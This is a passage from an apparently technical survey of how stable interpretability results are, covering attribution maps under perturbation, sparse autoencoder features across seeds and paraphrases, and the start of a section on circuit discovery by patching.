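The first studies of this kind came out in 2017 and 2018, before Yu and Kumbier's paper on PCS. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with two popular methods that need only the model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of an input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits, slight changes to the image changed the explanations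 from every method they tried, and LIME's changed most. They also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff in a way that lowered the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that would alter its attribution map but not the network's label. For up to 300 steps, they nudged the pixels in the direction that most changed the map, without moving any pixel by more than a fixed amount. Among the images that the network still labelled correctly, they kept the one whose map had changed most. In one case, they moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it. Of the three attribution methods they attacked, integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

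Ghorbani and colleagues also tried random noise, raising or lowering every pixel by 8 units. Across 512 photographs, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. An image of the usual size has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The maps therefore still had much in common, and the researchers report that random noise didn't substantially change the maps' overall shape. A claim that the network relies on the ears could still hold even though most of the top pixels have changed.

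Random noise resembles the noise a slightly worse camera would add, so it is a reasonable perturbation in Yu and Kumbier's sense. An optimised alteration is reasonable only if someone might want to mislead the person reading the attribution map, for example to hide the evidence behind a loan decision.

### Measurements on newer vision networks

Most of the early work used convolutional networks. Many vision systems now use transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them through attention. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including both kinds, in *Does Explainability Transfer?* They used the same 1,000 images for every network, made three slightly altered copies of each image, and recorded the largest change in the map. The table gives some of the averages, and lower numbers mean more stable maps.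 ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers. Every patch in ViT-B/16 can attend to every other, but Swin-B restricts attention to local windows.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 |
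| RISE (covers random parts of the image) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout (follows attention between patches) | – | 0.09 | – |

A method that is stable on one network can be very unstable on another. The figure of 17.18 is misleadingly high, because a few images account for most of it. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. They trace the instability to the formula for Grad-CAM++, which divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when all the patches interact. Grad-CAM doesn't make that division, and its median on the same network was at most 0.9. Comparing two methods on one network can show that the instability comes largely from the method.

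### Rewording a prompt

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so to test attributions for a language model, a researcher can reword the prompt, repeat part of it or add something irrelevant. These edits may also change the model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that after answering a question correctly, GPT-4.1 got a reworded version wrong 4.4% of the time and Llama 3 8B did so 26.2% of the time. When the answer changes, a different attribution doesn't mean the method is bad, so a stability check should leave out those cases or report them separately.

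*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) examined methods for finding the turns in a conversation that explain why a language model gave an unsafe answer. It tested them by rewording each of the user's turns and leaving the assistant's replies unchanged. The F1 score of the paper's main method, which reflects both missed turns and false alarms, fell from 61.9 to 46.9. The rank correlation between its scores before and after the rewording was only 0.419. These are large changes for a rewording that shouldn't affect the meaning. But the model might have replied differently to the new wording, so some of the loss could come from testing unnatural conversations.

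Adding a single token to a prompt can change which tokens an attribution method marks as important. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added a token to the end of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. These figures are rough because they come from only ten prompts, and the models are now several generations old. A researcher repeating the test should also rerun the method on the unchanged prompt, because methods that sample random variations can give different scores for identical inputs.

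Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, compared attributions only when the answer stayed the same. They used GPT-2, a small, old model, and divided each prompt into instructions, background passages and a question. Removing one part at a time and measuring the effect on the answer gave the most stable ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In a typical example, this method gave 92% of the credit to the question, because the model can't produce the answer without it. That result is stable, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which passage the model used.

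Sengupta and colleagues' own method credits each part of the prompt only with information that the rest doesn't supply. Its rank correlation was 0.31, which they defend as a consequence of giving no credit for repeated information. But if the crucial sentence appears twice, both copies score zero, even though the model couldn't have answered without at least one of them.

### Changing the training data or the network

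A researcher making a claim about cats and dogs, or about networks trained in a certain way, also has to compare the maps that separately trained networks give for the same image. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) bases such a check on algorithmic stability, an idea from learning theory about how much a result depends on individual training examples. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues divided the training images into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compared the map from the network that hadn't trained on it with the maps from those that had.

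The two networks' maps should be similar when both classify the image correctly but differ when only one does, since the same evidence can hardly explain both a right and a wrong answer. Fel and colleagues therefore looked for a cut-off distance between maps that separates the two cases. Their consistency score is 1 if some cut-off separates them perfectly and 0 if no cut-off helps to separate them.

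They calculated this score for ordinary networks and for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. On small colour photographs, the score for plain gradients rose from 0.15 with ordinary networks to 0.81 with 1-Lipschitz ones. The score for Grad-CAM barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.67, and the score for Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.49 to 0.24. The networks were all about 78% accurate, well below what ordinary networks can achieve on these images, so the advantage might be smaller with more accurate networks.

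Fel and colleagues also trained networks on data with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Consistency fell, but a standard measure of descriptive accuracy hardly changed, since an attribution map can describe a badly trained network correctly.

Attributions sometimes unavoidably differ between networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two networks are equally accurate on film reviews, but one relies more on "very" and the other more on "good". A faithful ranking has to order the words differently for each network, a stable one has to keep the order the same, and a complete one can't leave them tied.

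The paper's evidence from language models is preliminary. The researchers made ten variants of a model by adding random noise to its weights, then ranked the words in each sentence by attention. For 88% of the 59 pairs of neighbouring words, the order differed in more than a tenth of comparisons. The figure was 14.5% when the variants were made by a little further training, which changes the weights much less. The result clearly depends in large part on the choice of perturbation. One way to avoid the unstable order is to score a pair such as "very good" as a single unit.

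### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

Yu's group developed a method that does this, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018). ACD predates PCS as a named framework, but Yu presented the two together in her 2022 lecture.

ACD first needs a score for any group of words or pixels. Contextual decomposition, which researchers have since adapted to circuits, provides one by splitting the activity in every layer into a part $\beta$ from the group and a part $\gamma$ from everything else. When a layer multiplies its input by weights, the method multiplies each part separately and divides any added constant between them. Many layers also contain a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. There the rule is

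$$\beta'=\text{ReLU}(\beta),\qquad \gamma'=\text{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If the group contributes 3 and the rest contributes −5, the total is −2 and the ReLU outputs 0. The method splits this 0 into 3 from the group and −3 from the rest, so the group's contribution isn't lost when the rest cancels it. The value of $\beta$ at the last layer is the group's score.

ACD then builds a hierarchy by starting with single words or pixels and adding neighbours to the highest-scoring ones, giving priority to the additions that raise the score most. For "not very good", it can show that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" reverses the meaning of the whole phrase. For a photograph that a network labelled "puck", ACD showed that the network was also using the hockey player's skates.

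Singh and colleagues tested the stability of these hierarchies on handwritten digits. They used five standard attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and applied each to 100 images. They ranked the pixels by when each joined the hierarchy and compared the rankings before and after the attack. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76. When they built the hierarchy by covering groups of pixels instead of using contextual decomposition, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.26.

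They conclude that ACD captures fundamental aspects of an image and ignores spurious noise. Ignoring noise may be useful if the aim is to learn what distinguishes a 4 from a 9. But in this test, unlike in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, the noise changed the network's answer. An explanation of why the network now answers "9" has to include whatever caused the change, and a nearly unchanged hierarchy may leave it out. The scores within the hierarchy could still show the cause, but the test compared only the order of the pixels.

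### Should an explanation of a brittle network be stable?

Researchers disagree about what an unstable map shows. Ghorbani and colleagues trace the instability to the network rather than the attribution methods. A gradient map measures how the network's output responds to tiny changes at one input. If that response differs after the input changes, both maps are correct and the network is fragile.

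Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a user who reads that the ears in a picture matter will expect the same of nearly identical pictures. If the explanation doesn't hold for those pictures, it is of little use for prediction. They think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model isn't. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influences the output, including noise in the background, but someone studying the subject behind the data needs only the aspects that the model uses consistently. That person may have to demand an explanation that is more stable than the model.

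A small example shows how a network can keep its prediction while its gradient changes completely. Suppose the score for "cat" depends on two measurements:

$$S=x_1+x_2+0.01\sin(100x_1)$$

The gradient for $x_2$ is always 1, while the gradient for $x_1$ is $1+\cos(100x_1)$, which varies between 0 and 2. At $x_1=0.031$ it is almost 0, so $x_1$ seems irrelevant. At $x_1=0.063$ it is about 2, so $x_1$ seems twice as important as $x_2$. Between these points, the score rises by only about 0.03, but the gradient changes by about 62 times as much as the input.

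Both gradients are correct for tiny changes. But if someone raises $x_1$ by a whole unit, the score rises by 1, give or take 0.02, as one would expect if the two measurements mattered equally. Much of the disagreement goes away once the researcher says how large a change her claim covers. "The network relies on the ears" is usually a claim about covering or blurring them, not about changing each pixel by a hundredth, so she shouldn't base it on a gradient that holds only for tiny changes.

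A researcher making a claim about the network should accept and report instability that comes from the network itself. If blurring the ears changes the network's answer in one picture but not in an almost identical one, "relies on the ears" is too general, and a map that highlighted the ears in both would be wrong. But she must first rule out the method as the cause, because the failure of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 shows that instability doesn't always come from a fragile network.

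Adding a little noise to a photograph of a cat or dog doesn't change the animal. If part of the attribution map changes with the noise, that change reflects the network or the attribution method, so a researcher making a claim about cats and dogs should leave that part out. The parts that stay the same still need the other PCS checks, because a network can consistently rely on furniture in the background.

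A map should also change when the network's behaviour changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added increasing noise to images for malaria diagnosis and compared the resulting Grad-CAM maps with those for the original images. The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild noise, but both it and the networks' confidence fell as the noise grew. At high noise the networks were no longer responding to the images in the same way, so the fall in correlation is not a failure of Grad-CAM.

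### Training networks to have stable explanations

Another approach is to make the network itself less brittle. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) explains why this can work, using a model with a single layer, $H(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ contains the weights and $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, so for any two inputs

$$\frac{\lVert \text{change in gradient}\rVert}{\lVert \text{change in input}\rVert}\le \sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

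where $\sup|H''|$ is the greatest curvature of $H$. Less curvature or smaller weights therefore mean more stable gradients. The paper combines adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, with smoothing of the network's internal activity.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, build the explanation into the network. In its simplest form, the model is

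$$F(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,x_i$$

This looks like a linear regression, except that a neural network calculates the coefficients $\theta_i$ afresh for each input. The coefficients are the explanation. Without a further restriction they could change wildly from one input to the next, so training minimises

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla F(x)-\theta(x)\rVert$$

In a true linear model, the gradient equals the coefficients. The penalty therefore pushes the network to behave like a linear model around each input, more strongly when $\lambda$ is larger. The full version replaces the raw inputs $x_i$ with a few learned concepts, such as the strokes of a digit.

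On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On two other data sets, a mild penalty often improved accuracy, but strengthening it eventually reduced accuracy. The explanations were consistently more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and the other methods in the comparison.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained larger vision transformers to give consistent attributions when an image is flipped from left to right. The attribution map should flip with the image, so a map that stayed unchanged would usually be wrong. The stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one network and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, while accuracy fell slightly.

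These methods produce a different network. If a hospital already uses a brittle classifier, a stable explanation of its retrained replacement does not show how the old one produced its outputs. The methods can still improve a network that is not yet in use, provided that they make its computation smoother and not just its attribution maps.

### Stability from smoothing

A researcher can also leave the network alone and smooth the map, which is easier but riskier. In the earlier example with two measurements, SmoothGrad with random noise of about 0.03 would give $x_1$ a score between 0.99 and 1.01 everywhere. These scores describe well how the network responds to large changes, but they hide that some tiny changes to $x_1$ have twice the expected effect and others almost none, which an auditor worried about tampering would need to know.

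*DAVE* (2026) separates the gradient of a vision transformer into stable and unstable parts and keeps the stable one. Some of what it filters out comes from the way the transformer divides the image into patches. This is noise when the claim is about the world, but it may not be when the claim is about the network, because if the network responds differently at the edges of patches, that difference is part of how it computes its answer.

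A map that always highlights the centre of the picture has a local Lipschitz ratio of zero. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, attention rollout came close to this extreme. It was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a pixel chosen at random.

RISE was the second most stable method on that network, and its maps were even more diffuse. Nishankar and colleagues also covered pixels in order of importance and checked whether the output fell in line with the scores. On this test RISE came first of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16 and attention rollout came last, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction, so the order is only suggestive. Still, a low ratio or a diffuse map is not enough to judge whether a method describes the network well. The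 researcher can find out more by blurring the parts of the image that are dark in the smoothed map. If the network's answer changes, the smoothed map has left out something the network uses.

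## Checking features learned by sparse autoencoders

An attribution scores pixels or words, which exist independently of training, whereas the features of an SAE are themselves a product of training. A researcher who reports that a language model has a feature for court citations therefore needs to know whether another training run would have produced it. She also needs to know whether the feature still activates on paraphrases of the same text.

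### How an SAE produces its features

Let $x$ be a language model's activity at one layer while it processes one token, usually a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The SAE's encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and its decoder uses these to rebuild $x$:

$$f=\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_i f_i\,a_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

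$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the same penalty as in the lasso. In the lasso the analyst supplies the variables, but SAE training also has to find the directions $a_i$, which leaves more room for different solutions that fit about equally well. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

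The researcher can test the dictionary's stability by retraining the SAE from another seed, which may change the directions. To test what she would say about a text, she can keep the dictionary and reword the text, so that only the activations can change.

### Matching features from two seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

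To compare the runs, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature with exactly one feature from the other run so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. Suppose features A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, with cosines of 0.90 and 0.85, and their cosines with B2 are 0.80 and 0.10. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

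Paulo and Belrose did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold is far above chance, since the best of 32,768 random directions in this layer's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

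Some features without a counterpart were still meaningful. The labels of such features predicted their activity less well on average than the labels of shared features did, but some did very well. One feature, labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably not have known about it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

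### The case for consistent features

Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion in 2025. Their paper *Position* (not the audit of causal claims with the same short title) argues that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE. If features change with the seed, other groups can't replicate findings about them, and someone has to label the whole dictionary again after each run. Consistency matters even more when a company trains an SAE on private data, because outsiders can't check the features against the data.

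They measure consistency by the average cosine over the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of $n$ features:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i,a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored an average of 0.80. This isn't directly comparable with the 42%, which is a share above a threshold. If every pair had a cosine of 0.65, the average would be 0.65 and the share would be zero. But the runs were more alike than Paulo and Belrose's, since about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The dictionaries were half the size and came from another part of the network. Song and colleagues had also chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is close to a best case.

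The two groups disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent and SAEs with the lasso penalty less so, while Paulo and Belrose found lasso SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at matched sparsity. This may partly be because many features in Song and colleagues' lasso SAEs hardly ever activated, which lowered the average consistency of those SAEs.

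Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to agree. If two dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ features at a time, and no two combinations of $k$ features give the same result, the dictionaries must be identical apart from order and scale. But the proof requires a particular set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. Their smallest simulation, with 16 features and $k=3$, would need 940,800 examples, and they used 50,000. The TopK SAE still recovered the true features almost perfectly (0.97 on the same scale), so the condition is stricter than necessary. For a real dictionary with thousands of features, the required number of examples is impossibly large and the reconstruction is never exact, so the theorem does not apply.

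Some researchers object that a single run is good enough for exploring a model. Song and colleagues agree, but want the features' consistency across runs to be measured before anyone bases a safety claim or a circuit on them.

### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average share was about 0.75, but few features were near it, since many recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

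The unstable features contributed less to the SAE's reconstruction. Removing them hardly affected it, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. The labels for unstable features also tended to describe spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy similar subspaces, so the features differ but span much the same directions. Suppose, for example, that part of a model's activity varies evenly in all directions within a plane. One SAE has three features in that plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and an SAE from another run has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two active features, so their loss is the same. But the closest match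 between the two runs has a cosine of 0.5, so all six features would count as unstable at a threshold of 0.7.

The real subspaces are much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the space's 768 dimensions (59–65%). Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal, so similarity between them means little unless it is compared with chance. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run, and it did almost as well on another run, which is stronger evidence.

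In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours tend to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place features. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia 70M, the more crowded one was the stable one 82% of the time. Choosing by how often each feature activates was right only 61% of the time. Using six such statistics from a single run was right 87% of the time, which could spare researchers from retraining. These figures leave out features that reappeared in some runs but not others, which are probably the hardest to classify.

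Geometry alone might explain the result. If the plane had eight evenly spaced features instead of three, any direction in another run would lie within 22.5° of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.92, whether or not the two had the same role. Lim and colleagues therefore checked when the matched features activate. For stable features, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates' activations were almost uncorrelated. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. After the rotation, crowding predicted nothing. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts to which every run devotes many features.

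The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of a model's activity with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full version, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% did. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more data.

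### Changing the wording

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the dictionaries fixed and changed the text. They tested SAEs and transcoders for language models from five open-weight families. Transcoders are networks similar to SAEs, but they reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activity.

They took sentences from Wikipedia and, in each, chose a word with several meanings. They replaced one earlier word with a synonym, replaced all the earlier content words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. For each version they recorded the model's activity at the chosen word. They drew a box around these recordings, bounded by the lowest and highest values in each dimension, and searched it for the point at which the 20 most active features overlapped least with those for the original sentence. The table gives the Jaccard overlap, averaged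 over layers.

| Model | SAE, one synonym | SAE, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features are the same, and 0.78 means 17 or 18. The drops that Ladner and Althoff emphasise, 73% for one synonym and 95% for rephrasing, come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE.

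The search also makes the test harsher than a comparison of two sentences, because the box includes activity that neither sentence produces. If two versions produce the activity (1, 5) and (2, 3), for example, the box also contains (2, 5). In Ladner and Althoff's main example, a prompt asks how someone could culture a sample in a laboratory, and one permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". Their search found a point in the box where all four biological features drop out of the top eight, but they don't show that the sentence with "somebody" has this effect. A person trying to mislead an auditor can change only the words, and may have no sentence that produces the activity at that point.

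The language model may also treat the new wording differently. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction 21% of the time. In those cases, as with attributions, a different result doesn't count against the method.

### A certified bound on the gap

An SAE that always activated the same features would have a perfect overlap, so Ladner and Althoff also bound how far the reconstruction can be from the model's activity $h$ anywhere in the box $\mathcal H$:

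$$\lVert h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H$$

The left side is the largest error in any single number. Searching for points with large errors gives a lower limit on the worst-case error. They get an upper limit from a verifier, a program that passes the whole box through the SAE at once.

The difficulty is that $\sigma$ has a bend. Suppose $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and a feature's input $z$ can be anywhere from −1 to 3. The verifier encloses the bent curve between two parallel lines, $0.75z$ and $0.75z+0.75$. The true output always lies between them, so the bound is certain to hold. But each band also includes values that can't occur, and this excess accumulates over thousands of features, so the certified $\delta$ can be much larger than the true worst error.

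Both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just slack in the verifier. To reduce it, Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE for one layer of GPT-2 with a combined loss:

$$(1-\tau)\times\text{reconstruction error}+\tau\times\text{size of the set of possible errors}$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The bound was still loose, with a median of about 50, although the boxes in that layer extended a median of only 0.69 from their centres.

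Training helped much less with the top 20 features, the ones an auditor would read. The verifier can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could outrank it. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 met this condition. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2. The comparison is also awkward because the retrained SAE has 14 active features on average, so its top 20 usually includes some inactive ones.

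Compressing a language model after an SAE has been trained on it changes the SAE's input, even if the text stays the same. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) removed up to half of the weights from four models. Removing the smallest weights damaged the existing SAEs most. Choosing weights by both their size and how active their inputs usually are did much less damage. The middle layers were the most vulnerable. An auditor should therefore retest an existing SAE before using it on a compressed model.

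### Feature sensitivity

Readers of the label "harmful requests" will assume that the feature activates on harmful requests in general. Labels are usually written from texts that activated the feature, which doesn't test this assumption. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated each feature and had it write ten similar ones. They define a feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

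They didn't show the language model the label, because a failure could then have meant either a bad label or an unreliable feature. When people compared 62 of the failed texts with real examples, they rated 79% as indistinguishable, compared with 83% for further real examples. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features. Someone who knows a feature only by its label should also test texts written from the label, since she is relying on both the label and the feature.

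Most features did well. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of those tested had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The proportions are probably higher across the whole SAE, because the test left out rare features and those that needed a long context. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" activates in place of a general one such as "mathematics".

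In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to study rare features in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Features active on at least half of the texts almost always stayed active after rewording. For features active on 0.5–5% of the texts, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$, the number of features that can be active at once, rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary width made little difference. The drop was caused by the cut-off at $k$. In one case, a feature ranked 128th of the 128 that could be active fell to 155th after a paraphrase and switched off.

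This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found that width mattered and that SAEs with more active features were more sensitive. But their dictionaries were far larger, most had a different design, and their test excluded the rarest features. Huang and colleagues also applied the SAE to activity averaged over each text, although its reconstruction training used single tokens, so their numbers may not carry over to ordinary use.

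### What stability costs in reconstruction

A researcher can make features more stable across both seeds and paraphrases by choosing a smaller $k$, but the reconstruction gets worse. The table compares this with other remedies, using mean squared error where the studies give it.

| Remedy | Effect on stability | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce $k$ from 128 to 32 | Sensitivity of rare features rises from 0.497 to 0.645 | Error rises from 0.89 to 1.35 |
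| Force a wide gap at the cut-off | Sensitivity falls from 0.585 to 0.428 | Error rises from 0.880 to 3.584 |
| Train active features to stay above their rivals in a paraphrase | Sensitivity rises from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts | Error rises from 0.880 to 0.888 |
| Build the dictionary from features that recur across runs | Few unstable features remain | Close to an ordinary SAE |
| Train with the certified bound | Bound falls by about 90% | Slightly worse |

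The first three rows come from Huang and colleagues. The third remedy added only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and made no clear difference on a Gemma model, though it seems to require almost no extra computation. Ladner and Althoff also tried a form of their training that takes less computation and adjusts only a small part of the SAE. The version with the tightest bound had a reconstruction error of 766, compared with 16 for full retraining.

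Gerasimov and colleagues built the dictionary in the fourth row by pooling the features of several runs, removing duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features most likely to recur, and briefly training the resulting dictionary. Further training made some features less likely to recur, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

Other methods constrain the dictionary from the start. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, tie each feature's direction to reference points computed from the data. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what the dictionary can represent. In 2024, Luke Marks and colleagues instead added a regularisation term that pushes SAEs trained side by side towards the same features. Agreement between them is not evidence that the features are stable, because the SAEs were trained to agree. A researcher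 would have to compare them with an SAE trained separately.

### Does seed dependence discredit a feature?

Stability checks like these are part of PCS, but most of this work developed without it. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Ladner and Althoff don't cite PCS. Tian and colleagues don't cite it either, though they do cite a paper Yu co-wrote on describing parts of a network in words.

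Under PCS, a researcher shouldn't interpret the parts of a result that change under a reasonable perturbation, and changing the random seed is clearly reasonable. That would rule out reading an unstable feature as one of the model's own units, but the feature isn't necessarily an artefact. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the SAE had twice as many features as the data. The learned features matched the true ones well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77), because the same true feature had several good approximations and each run could learn a different one.

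To try to find out which situation she is in, the researcher can check whether a few features from a second dictionary together reproduce her feature's activity on new texts, and whether they do this better than they reproduce activity along a random direction. In the example with the plane, the feature at 0° is exactly the sum of the features at 60° and 300° in the other run. If her feature passes the check, the two dictionaries probably describe the same activity in different terms, and she can make claims about the activity that the features span together. She still can't assume that switching off one feature would have the same effect as switching off its nearest counterpart.

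If the second run doesn't reproduce the feature, it may be an accident of one seed or a rare pattern that the second run missed. More runs or an intervention on the language model itself can help distinguish these possibilities. Unstable features have low average importance, but some may still matter to a safety researcher looking for something the model does only rarely.

Seed dependence most weakens claims that a feature is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and confirm that none is dangerous. If an auditor searches one dictionary for a feature related to deception and finds nothing, a dictionary trained with another seed might still contain such a feature. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about a third of each run's features were missing from all eight other runs.

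## Checking circuits across prompts, datasets and methods

A stable feature shows at most what a network represents at one layer. A circuit is a claim about how the network gets from a prompt to an answer, usually given as a list of connections. If the list changes with the prompts or scoring rule, the researcher has to work out whether her method is unreliable or the network does the task in more than one way.

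### How researchers find a circuit

The components of a language model are mainly MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and attention heads. An edge joins two components if the earlier one's output feeds into the later one. Pythia 1.4B has 80,581 edges, and a circuit may contain 2–3% of them.

Researchers score the edges by patching. In a common test task, indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt might be "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to", and the right answer is "Anna". Let $Y$ be the margin by which the model prefers "Anna" to "Tom". The researcher also runs a corrupted prompt that lacks the cue, for example one with a different name in place of the second "Tom". She then repeats the original run, but makes edge $e$ carry its value from the corrupted run. The score is

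$$S(e)=Y_{\text{patched}}-Y_{\text{original}}$$

If the margin falls from 3.0 to 1.8, the edge's score is −1.2. She averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign. To test the circuit, she patches all the other edges at once and checks whether the model's answers stay the same.

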